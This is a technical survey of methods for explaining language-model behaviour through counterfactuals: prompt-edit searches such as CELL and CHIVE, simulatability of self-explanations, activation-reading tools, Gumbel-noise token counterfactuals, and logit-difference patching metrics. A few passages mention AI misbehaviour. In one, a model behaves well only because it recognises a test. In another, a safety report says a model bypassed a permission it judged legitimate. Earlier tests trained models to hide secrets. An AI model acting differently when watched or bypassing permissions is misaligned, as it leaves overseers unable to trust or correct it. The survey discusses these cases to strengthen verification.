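*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) uses a weaker but more practical definition, by which a set of edits is minimal if no smaller part of it would also have worked. The algorithm masks each word or sentence separately, then tries combinations in order of size, skipping any that contain a set it has already found. A prompt can have several minimal edits by this definition, so it is misleading to speak of *the* edit that changes a response. In the paper's case studies,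 the algorithm found an average of 2.4 to 5 minimal edits per prompt, and it was set to stop at five.

A more serious problem is that CELL draws only one response for each edited prompt, and a second response to the *original* prompt might also have contradicted the first by chance. Suppose this happens 5% of the time. A search that tries 30 edits, none of which has any effect, then has a $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, chance of finding at least one apparent success. CELL's contradiction rate rose from 75% at temperature 0.25 to 84% at 1.75, while the baseline's barely changed. We would expect this if chance contradictions were helping the search, but it doesn't prove that they were. A simple control would be to draw as many responses to the original prompt as the search makes calls, and measure how often at least one passes the threshold.

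Goethals and colleagues solve part of this by scoring many responses to each prompt. They ran "Create a horrible short story about a dog" through GPT-2 100 times. The stories were mostly negative in sentiment, but some were positive, so no single story could show the effect of "horrible". Removing the word raised the average sentiment above zero, although many stories remained negative. "Horrible" therefore explains the negative average, but it would not explain, for example, why very negative stories occur at all. The user must decide which summary of the responses matters. For toxic output, which is rare, the researchers use the share of toxic responses among 100 instead of an average.

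Even with repeated sampling, a search that tries many edits can find some that seem to work only by chance. In the toxicity study with Llama, the search found the maximum of five explanations for every prompt, and most were single words. Toxicity may have depended on many words at once, or the share of toxic responses, which was low to begin with, may sometimes have fallen below the threshold by luck.

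An edit can satisfy the scoring function without explaining the response. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates CELL on the question "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?", which the model answers with "Airline". After ten calls, the search changes "way to" into "price to", and the model answers "$1,099". The NLI model reports a contradiction, although a price doesn't contradict an airline. The edit shows only that the model gives a price when asked for one.

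The preference score has a similar weakness because it measures how well the new response answers the old question. Any edit that changes the subject will tend to lower the score, which may be why flip rates were so high with it. Luss and colleagues note that their problem generalises adversarial attacks, which look for a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A search can similarly find an edit that exploits errors in its own scoring model, so it is worth having a person or an unrelated model check the result.

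### From single responses to measured rates

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) avoids several of these problems by starting from a specific behaviour and measuring how often it occurs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built it as part of a research programme at Anthropic and describe it in *Would this change your answer?*. It has four steps.

1. **Sampling.** The target model writes 30 responses to each prompt at temperature 1. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
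2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. For each case it writes a yes/no question that can be answered from a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigation.** An agent, also running on Opus, forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target model writes 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and another model answers the fixed question for every one.
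4. **Review.** A judge that took no part in the investigation scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only well-supported investigations survive. The judge is independent in the sense that it works separately, but it is again Opus 4.6.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then said the range was 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

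Further edits tested other explanations. The error rate was 93% when the function appeared without the surrounding code, so that code wasn't the cause. Changing the names to `upper` and `lower` gave a rate of 57%, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters actually did lowered it only to 73%. Replacing `max` alone lowered the rate to about 17%, and replacing `min` alone lowered it to about 7%. Since renaming either one nearly removes the error, the edit that renames both is not minimal in Goethals and colleagues' sense. But the full set of experiments explains more than a minimal edit would, because it shows that the error depends on the two names appearing together.

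The method also works on stories. A user's phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" led a model to turn a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the agent changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. A yes/no question must be able to capture the behaviour, so CHIVE studies one property of a story at a time and ignores every other difference between the texts.

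### Testing an explanation by its predictions

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than treating the agent's written explanations as true. Those explanations are often convincing, but a language model wrote them and may have missed an important cause. The measured effects can also test other explanations, because a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

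Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was coherent but gave the reader a wrong idea of how GPT-4 answers questions.

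To measure this, let $C^*$ be the set of new inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. If $h(x')$ is the answer a reader infers for input $x'$ and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o_{x'}\big]$$

which is the share of inferences that turn out to be right. A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the inputs in $C^*$. It rewards explanations that apply to many different cases, since an explanation could otherwise be precise by implying almost nothing. Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions, which they consider low. Precision also didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make those explanations more accurate.

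Nobody can infer the exact wording of a free-text response, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks an explanation into small units, such as "mention the key event", and measures how many of them appear in the new response. In tests with human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries, but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Even the news scores may overstate how much the explanations help, because almost any summary mentions the key event, and a reader could have predicted that without an explanation.

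*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares the predictions that people and language models make about a model's behaviour before and after they see its explanation, and credits the explanation only with the improvement. Karvonen and colleagues apply the same principle to tools that read a model's activations.

### Do tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues turned their experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded everything in between. A 50-point change is far more than chance would usually produce with 30 responses on each side. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because the investigating agent had thought each one worth testing.

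For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. The researchers kept claims with a concrete mechanism, balanced the true and false ones, and removed edits that changed several things at once or whose effect didn't reproduce in a second run. This left 1,294 claims. The filters exclude some of what makes open-ended text difficult, such as a story whose protagonist changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

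A predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could make up to five calls to one of three tools. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into features with short labels. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

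| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, without the filters, and with more tool calls.

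The main reason seems to be that the tools' output usually mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them, and both were already in the conversation given to the predictor. The natural-language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims examined. Vaguer hints of a link were more common, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation alone raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

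Some of the autoencoder's output was misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because the name was a default value in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions of that word repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

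The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an odd habit. In those tests, the tools could reveal a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt. But natural behaviour is usually caused by some ordinary part of the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part.

Evidence from only four cases suggests that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them. This weakens the defence that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. Karvonen and colleagues took published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. For every case, the models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

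The test has limits that favour reading the conversation. Every claim concerns a prompt edit with a clean, measurable effect, so anyone with access to the model could run the experiment. A note appended to the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* argues that such tools should be most useful where the experiment can't be run. For instance, a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and it can be very hard to write a version of the test that looks real. The researchers also excluded activation patching and steering, because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment. Their result therefore applies to reading activations, and they did not test how much one can learn by altering them.

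Even so, the work bears on how AI companies report their findings. In a blog post about it, Karvonen and colleagues discuss statements from Anthropic's safety reports, such as one that a model viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. That statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence until someone tests them with an intervention.

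### Training a model to predict the effects of edits

The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its own response and a claim about a prompt edit, and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No". They did the same with Qwen3.5-397B, which ran its own investigations so that it couldn't be learning from a stronger model. On investigations held out from training, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations.

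The training also carried over to a different task, in which the prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and the model is asked whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes almost every time. When the hint was the user's own opinion about a moral dispute, the trained model said yes in 82% of the cases where removing the hint changed its answer and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model still said yes too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where removing that kind of hint changed its answer.

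To test whether the models had learned to introspect, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the data about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training therefore seems to teach general regularities about how a model responds to its prompts, which another model can learn equally well.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they contained confident claims about what specific edits would do, and those claims were often wrong.

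## What would this same output have been under a change?

CHIVE measures how often a model behaves in a certain way, so it can't show what one particular response, such as a grim story, would have been if one phrase in the prompt had been different. Running the edited prompt once doesn't show this either, because the new story also depends on the new random draws made when sampling it.

Sampling randomness can easily hide the effect of the edit. Suppose the next token is "Paris", "Rome" or "London", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of .67, .24 and .09, and two independent draws disagree 49% of the time. Suppose an edit to the prompt then moves the logits slightly, to 1.8, 1.1 and 0. A draw from before the edit and a draw from after it disagree 52% of the time. Nearly all of that disagreement would have occurred without the edit, so nobody can tell from a single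 pair of responses whether the edit made the difference.

The obvious remedy is to use the same randomness in both runs. Two groups independently worked out how to do this in 2024. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it mainly to changes to the model, while Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied it to changes to the words.

### A token as logit plus noise

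To reuse the randomness, one first has to separate it from the model's calculations. Both groups do this with the Gumbel-max trick. For every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number $g_i$, adds it to the token's logit $u_i$, and chooses the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(u_i + g_i)$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$. This choice reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. For token $i$ to win, its total must equal some value $x$ and every other total must be lower. The density of the first event is $e^{u_i - x}e^{-e^{u_i - x}}$, and the probability that token $j$ falls below $x$ is $e^{-e^{u_j - x}}$. Multiplying these together and integrating over all values of $x$ gives

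$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u_i - x}\, e^{-Z e^{-x}}\, dx, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{u_j}.$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns this into $e^{u_i}\int_0^\infty e^{-Zt}\,dt = e^{u_i}/Z$, which is the softmax formula. A model that samples this way generates text with the same probabilities as before, but all the randomness now comes from the noise. Once the noise is fixed, the prompt and the model determine the whole text.

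The table keeps the noise at 0.1 for Paris, 0.6 for Rome and −0.2 for London, and changes only the logits.

| Logits (Paris, Rome, London) | Total for Paris | Total for Rome | Total for London | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (original) | 2.1 | 1.6 | −0.2 | Paris |
| 1.8, 1.1, 0 (small edit) | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.2 | Paris |
| 1.2, 1.5, 0 (larger edit) | 1.3 | 2.1 | −0.2 | Rome |

Rome's noise is 0.5 higher than Paris's, so Paris is sampled as long as its logit leads by more than 0.5. Over all possible noise values, the small edit changes the token only 7% of the time, compared with the 52% disagreement between independent draws. The edit causes all of that 7%, because without it the two runs would be identical.

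This sampling method has a property called counterfactual stability: another token can replace the original only if the change multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the original's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model samples "A" when the probabilities are 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B". If a change raises "A" to 0.7 and lowers "B" to 0.3, the model must still sample "A". With Gumbel noise, "B" already had the lower sum of logit and noise, and the change widens the gap. An independent draw lacks this property and would give "B" 30% of the time.

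### Inferring the noise behind a finished text

Someone who runs the model can record the noise. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, which lets them regenerate the noise value for every word in the vocabulary. Often, though, the text already exists and nobody recorded the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues infer it in that case, using what they call hindsight Gumbel sampling.

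At each position, they run the model on the preceding text to get the logits. They then draw the highest total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log Z$, which is its distribution regardless of which token has it, and assign it to the token in the text. For every other token, they draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, cut off at the highest total so that the observed token keeps it. Subtracting the logits from the totals leaves the noise. Suppose the original logits are 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0 for "London", and the observed token is "Paris". If the highest total is 2.1, the noise is 0.1 for Paris, somewhere below 1.1 for Rome, and somewhere below 2.1 for London.

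Many noise values can produce the same text, so we can usually only assign probabilities to what the response would have been. Suppose we know only that the model chose "Paris" with the original logits. With the same noise, it would still choose "Paris" 57% of the time after the larger edit in the table, compared with 38% for a fresh draw. The first figure is higher because the original choice of "Paris" is evidence that the noise favoured that word.

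### Side effects of changing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test whether common ways of altering a model change more than they should. They took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, had the original model continue each by up to 25 tokens, inferred the noise, and replayed it through the altered model. Most of these sentences have nothing to do with the intended change, so a precise alteration should leave them unchanged. If an alteration has no effect on a sentence, holding the noise fixed gives an edit distance of exactly zero, whereas fresh samples could differ anyway.

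MEMIT, a method that rewrites a fact in the model's weights, changed unrelated sentences least, by 10–15%, measured as edit distance relative to length. The researchers used it to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand. Unrelated sentences changed more under the other interventions, which were steering towards honesty, steering from male to female biographies, and instruction tuning (training a model on examples of following instructions). After instruction tuning, a sentence that had wrongly described the academic Richard Joseph Grosh as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrongly described him as a politician instead.

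These distances show that the alterations change text they weren't meant to change, but not how many of the model's choices changed, since one different choice early on can produce a large edit distance. The instruction-tuned model is also a special case because instruction tuning is supposed to change how a model writes in general.

MEMIT did worse on sentences about the Louvre itself. The researchers collected 75 sentences from the original model that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome, as intended, and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The edit also disturbed other facts in some of the sentences where it worked. In one, the relocated museum "contains four major museums", including the British Museum.

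The 45.4% is probably higher than the rate at which the edited model produces "Paris" in fresh text. Every original sentence contained "Paris", so the inferred noise tends to favour that word, as in the example with 57% and 38%. The figure describes what these 75 sentences would have been under the edit. Measuring how often the edited model gets the new fact right requires fresh samples from it.

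### The same probabilities fit different noise

The main objection to all this is that a model's probabilities don't determine the counterfactual. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a simple example with two prompts and two possible answers. With numbers filled in, suppose a model answers "yes" to prompt A 30% of the time and to prompt B 40% of the time. The randomness behind this could work in at least two ways:

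| Outcome of the random draw | First noise model | Second noise model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to both prompts | 0% | 30% |
| "Yes" to A only | 30% | 0% |
| "Yes" to B only | 40% | 10% |
| "No" to both prompts | 30% | 60% |

Both noise models give the right probabilities for each prompt, so we can't tell them apart by sampling, however many samples we take. But if the model has just answered "yes" to A, the first noise model implies that its answer to B would certainly have been "no", and the second implies that it would certainly have been "yes". Researchers call this non-identifiability, meaning that the available data are compatible with more than one answer.

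Real samplers differ in this way too. Inverse transform sampling puts the tokens in a fixed order, gives each an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its probability, draws a random number, and picks the token whose interval contains it. Suppose the order is Paris, Rome, London and the number is 0.62. With the original logits, Paris covers 0 to 0.67, so the output is "Paris". After the small edit, Paris covers only 0 to 0.60, and the same number gives "Rome". If Rome had come first in the list, the output would have been "Paris" both times. The counterfactual therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary list.

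Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and defend Gumbel noise on several grounds. It doesn't depend on the order of the list, and it satisfies counterfactual stability. Later work has shown that other kinds of noise also satisfy counterfactual stability, so that property alone doesn't single out Gumbel noise. Their stronger argument uses a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed score, independent noise from one common distribution is added to every score, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If a choice among three or more options works this way and follows the softmax formula, the noise must be Gumbel noise.

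That result is a theorem, but it transfers the assumption to Thurstone's model, which he developed for human judgments. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and call their choice an appeal to precedent. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give a more practical defence in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. They point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a popular software library for running language models, implements Gumbel-max. If that sampler produced a text, Gumbel noise describes how the software picked the words. This defence doesn't cover a commercial model whose sampler is secret, or a text that a person wrote.

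Beckers argues that if we treat the sampling as truly random, we can learn nothing from the response to one prompt about how the draw would have gone for another. Running the model again on the changed prompt is then a valid way to generate counterfactuals, and it works with any model. On this account, reusing Gumbel noise shows only what the model might have written if the prompt had been different *and the response had stayed close to the original*. That restriction suits some purposes but hinders others, such as explaining a response by searching for prompt edits that change it a lot. Noise that favours the old wording makes those edits harder to find.

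I think Beckers is right that the probabilities alone can't justify the narrower question, but how much this matters depends on the claim. Sharing noise changes which responses are paired but not the distribution of each response. With enough draws, any valid noise model therefore gives the same average effect. A claim about one story, or about the share of responses that would have switched, does depend on the noise model.

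For averages, shared noise can simply save work. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, running each pair with the same noise. When two models tend to be right or wrong on the same draws, the random part of their scores largely cancels:

$$\text{Var}(\text{independent}) = \text{Var}(\text{shared}) + 2\,\text{Cov}$$

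Here the variances are of the difference between the two models' scores, and Cov is the covariance of the scores when the noise is shared. Sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%. But when a judge picks the better of two responses, the result depends on which responses are paired, and win rates changed when the models shared noise. With more than two models, even the ranking can change, no matter how many samples are taken.

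Researchers can check a counterfactual directly only in artificial settings. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an AI agent that configures a 5G base station from an operator's written request and then reports on the outcome. The operator may want to know what would have happened with a different request. The agent's own noise is on record, but the researchers have to use a simulator to infer the network's randomness, such as fading signals and bursts of traffic. Their "real" network was a more detailed simulation, so they could rerun it with the altered request and the same random seed. Across 100 test cases, their method predicted this rerun's throughput with an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for an independent run of the "real" network. The test shows that they can recover hidden noise well enough to be useful. It doesn't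 answer Beckers, because the researchers assume that the run with the same seed is the true counterfactual.

### Changing a word in the response

Chatzi and colleagues ask what a model would have written if it had chosen one word differently. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short fantasy story in which Captain Lyra finds the Golden Isle, reaches for its treasure, and ends up alone and full of regret. They then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words and involved a sea goddess and eternal youth. With the original noise, the next sentence and a half stayed the same before the story changed to one in which Maeve wishes for her lost love to return and he does.

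Because the noise was the same, the new name must have caused the happy ending, at least under the Gumbel model. The name may have changed one close choice between two words, with the plot following from there, and with a different draw of the noise that choice might have gone the other way. So this result doesn't show that the model tends to give captains called Maeve happy endings. Other small changes had varied effects. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story, while replacing "sea" with "blue" led to another happy reunion.

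To measure the similarity more systematically, the researchers used 2,000 questions that users had asked chatbots. In each response they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. The text after the replacement was closer to the original, by edit distance, when they reused the noise than when they drew it afresh. This held for both models they tested, at every temperature, and when they restricted sampling to the most probable tokens, which removes the guarantee of stability. Inverse transform sampling also produced closer text than fresh noise, but the improvement was smaller than with Gumbel noise. The noise model therefore affects counterfactuals for ordinary responses as well as for contrived examples with two answers.

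They also looked for bias by having the models invent census records and then changing a person's sex or race. Among 114 people invented by Llama, men and women had the same median income. But when the researchers changed a man to a woman and regenerated the record with the same noise, the income usually stayed the same or fell. When they changed a woman to a man, it usually stayed the same or rose. The medians didn't show this, probably because the invented men and women differed in other ways. Changing the sex and sampling afresh many times would also have revealed the average effect, but reusing the noise also shows which individual records change.

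The same technique could help with the Louvre sentences, where it was unclear whether the edit had disturbed several facts or the word "Rome" alone had led the model to mention a pope. One could write "Rome" into the sentence and replay the noise through the unedited model. If the pope still appears, the word is enough to explain the mention.

Reusing noise becomes less effective as the response gets longer, because the noise is tied to positions rather than to words. Suppose the original response was "The Louvre is in Paris." and the new one begins "The Louvre is now in". The noise that favoured "Paris" was for the fifth word, which is now "in", so the model chooses the sixth word with the noise that originally favoured the full stop. After one inserted word, every later word gets noise from the wrong position, which is little better than fresh noise at keeping the text similar. Changing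 the prompt's length doesn't cause this problem if positions are counted from the start of the response, although simply reusing the same random seed can fail, as Chatzi and colleagues note. Deleting "trusty" was presumably harmless because the opening sentence was fixed and the replay began after it.

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) make the similarity adjustable for feedback on student writing. They infer the noise that would have made a language model produce a student's text, prompt the model for a version that deserves a different score, and replay the noise multiplied by $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ is meant to keep the rewrite closer to the student's wording. The prompt also includes the student's text, and the researchers found that the method depends heavily on this.

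Similarity was measured by edit distance, and validity by how well a judge model's scores agreed with the intended ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On summaries by schoolchildren, replaying the noise through a specially trained Llama model raised similarity from 0.32 to 0.39 and barely lowered validity, from 0.69 to 0.67. On longer essays by university students, similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.48, but validity fell from 0.61 to 0.40. Four experienced teachers compared the rewritten summaries with ones from a model told to edit as little as possible. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the replayed version closer to the original 62% of the time, but they didn't find it more useful overall.

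This is a sensible way to build a rewriting tool, but it doesn't establish what the student would have written. The student drew no Gumbel noise, and people plan and revise instead of writing one token at a time. Multiplying the noise by $\beta$ has the same effect as setting the temperature to $\beta$, because dividing both terms of $u_i + \beta g_i$ by $\beta$ doesn't change which total is highest. McNichols and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the summaries and 0.05 for the essays, so the rewriting is close to greedy decoding except where the student's word was improbable enough to need very large noise. They acknowledge that the results are counterfactuals for a stand-in model of writing.

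### Keeping the meaning instead of the noise

Even perfectly aligned noise preserves wording, which may not be what one wants to preserve. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure. An agent sees a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely, so the cautious agent becomes a brave one because of how the options are numbered.

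Their solution is to describe the action by a variable that keeps its meaning in both situations, here whether the agent is courageous. The method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind this variable from the observed action, which was cautious.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely the agent is to be cautious or courageous in the new situation.
3. Choose among the actions the model might take there, giving more weight to those that match.

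The agent facing the lion then becomes more likely to hide or run, whichever numbers those options have. For free text, the researchers sample many responses from the model and classify each one, so they don't need access to its logits. An expert can define the variable's categories, or another language model can propose them.

One experiment compared the emotion of a model's original continuation with that of a counterfactual one, generated after replacing the prompt's last token with the model's most probable alternative. The prompts came from Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For GPT2-XL, the most probable emotion changed in 2% of cases with the researchers' method and in 32% when they reused token noise. For a small Llama model, the figures were 5% and 37%. The gap was smaller when a language model invented the categories, with changes in 27% of cases against 54%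 for GPT2-XL and 41% against 67% for Llama.

The method selects responses using a classifier's emotion label, and success is measured by whether that label stays the same, so these numbers show only that the method preserves what it selects for. A fairer sign is that different counterfactuals for the same prompt were also closer to one another in overall meaning than with token noise, in 76% of comparisons for GPT2-XL and 72% for Llama. But neither result shows that the emotion *should* have stayed the same. If an edit changes "I love" to "I hate", we would expect the emotion to change, and a method that keeps it the same will understate the effect of the edit.

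The same problem affects their experiment on gender. They steered GPT2-XL from male towards female biographies, as Ravfogel and colleagues had done, and used profession as the variable to preserve. The profession changed in 4% of 250 biographies, compared with 40% when they used token noise. Pona and colleagues present this as removing an unwanted side effect. That is useful to someone who wants a matching biography of a woman in the same job, but it hides the effect from someone who wants to know whether steering gender also changes people's jobs.

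A meaning-level variable does not avoid non-identifiability either, because different noise models can produce the same probabilities for emotions or professions. But the researcher has to state what stays fixed, which makes the assumption easier to see and argue about.

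## What does a single-token logit comparison capture and miss?

Patching studies usually compare outputs using the logit difference, which is the gap between the logits of two candidate tokens at one position. It leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. This works well when the candidate answers are single tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome". Researchers also use it, or similar metrics, to study refusals, opinions and reasoning, where the next token may be a poor guide to the text that follows.

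### The difference and the patching score

For two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$, the logit difference is $u_a - u_b$. Softmax divides both exponentials by the same total $Z$, which cancels when we take the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{e^{u_a}/Z}{e^{u_b}/Z} = e^{u_a - u_b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u_a - u_b = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

If the logits are 2 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome", the difference is 1, and "Paris" is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as probable as "Rome". A difference of zero means the two are equally probable, and a negative difference means "Rome" is more probable. Because the softmax denominator cancels, the difference doesn't show how probable either token is. The probabilities could be 67% and 24%, or 0.067% and 0.024%.

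Raw differences are hard to compare across prompts, because a model may favour the right answer much more strongly for one landmark than for another. Zhang and Nanda follow earlier work in rescaling them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{changed}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 on the original prompt about the Eiffel Tower and −2 on the changed prompt about the Colosseum. Patching one activation from the first run into the second changes the difference to 1. The score is then $(1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6$, so the patch restored 60% of the gap, which doesn't mean that "Paris" now has a 60% chance. "Paris" was 20 times as probable as "Rome" in the original run, "Rome" was 7.4 times as probable as "Paris" in the changed run, and "Paris" is 2.7 times as probable as "Rome"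 after the patch.

A score can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the wrong way. It also becomes unstable when the two prompts have similar logit differences. If these are only 0.1 apart, a patch that adds 0.3 scores 3. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) avoids this problem in its search for the components that make a model cite a source. It measures the logit of an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, minus that of a full stop, and keeps only examples where the two prompts produce clear, opposite preferences. This makes the scores steadier, but they apply only to cases where the model's choice was already clear.

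### Why patching studies prefer it

Each component of the model adds its output to a running vector, and apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a linear function of the final vector. A component that pushes the vector towards "Paris" and away from "Rome" therefore adds roughly the same amount to the logit difference whatever the other components contribute, but its effect on other measures depends heavily on the starting point. The table shows the effect of adding 2 to the difference, assuming that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only tokens with non-negligible probability.

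| Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Change in its log-probability | Does the top token change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | +1.98 | No |
| −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% | +1.00 | Yes |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | +0.02 | No |

The component looks about 30 times as important in the middle row as in the others when its effect is measured by probability. Log-probability works well while "Paris" is unlikely, but it hardly changes once "Paris" is nearly certain. Accuracy changes only in the middle row. A model's answer usually depends on many components that each contribute a little, but measuring by accuracy attributes the whole effect to whichever one happens to move the right answer into first place.

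The logit difference also cancels anything that affects both tokens equally. Zhang and Nanda imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names. In the sentence where John gives a book to Mary, patching this head could make "Mary" more probable, even though the head doesn't help distinguish Mary from John. Subtracting John's logit from Mary's removes the shared increase.

Probability is also limited because it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right name for the original prompt had an average probability of just 0.03 on the changed prompt, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022 and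 went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability. The logit difference detected both heads in both tests.

The choice of measure can even change which token position appears to matter most for a fact. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers compared the effect of patching at the last token of a landmark's name with the effect of patching at the middle tokens. When they swapped one landmark for another, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large by probability but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the smaller effect by logit difference.

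Another option is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of every possible next token in two runs. It identified both of the opposing heads too. It detects changes that a comparison of two tokens would miss, but it also counts changes unrelated to the question.

### What two logits leave out

The next table gives logits that would produce the differences in the worked example. For simplicity, the vocabulary has only three tokens.

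| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | "the" | Logit difference | Score | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 94% |
| Changed prompt | 3 | 5 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 11% |
| Patch raises "Paris" | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 72% |
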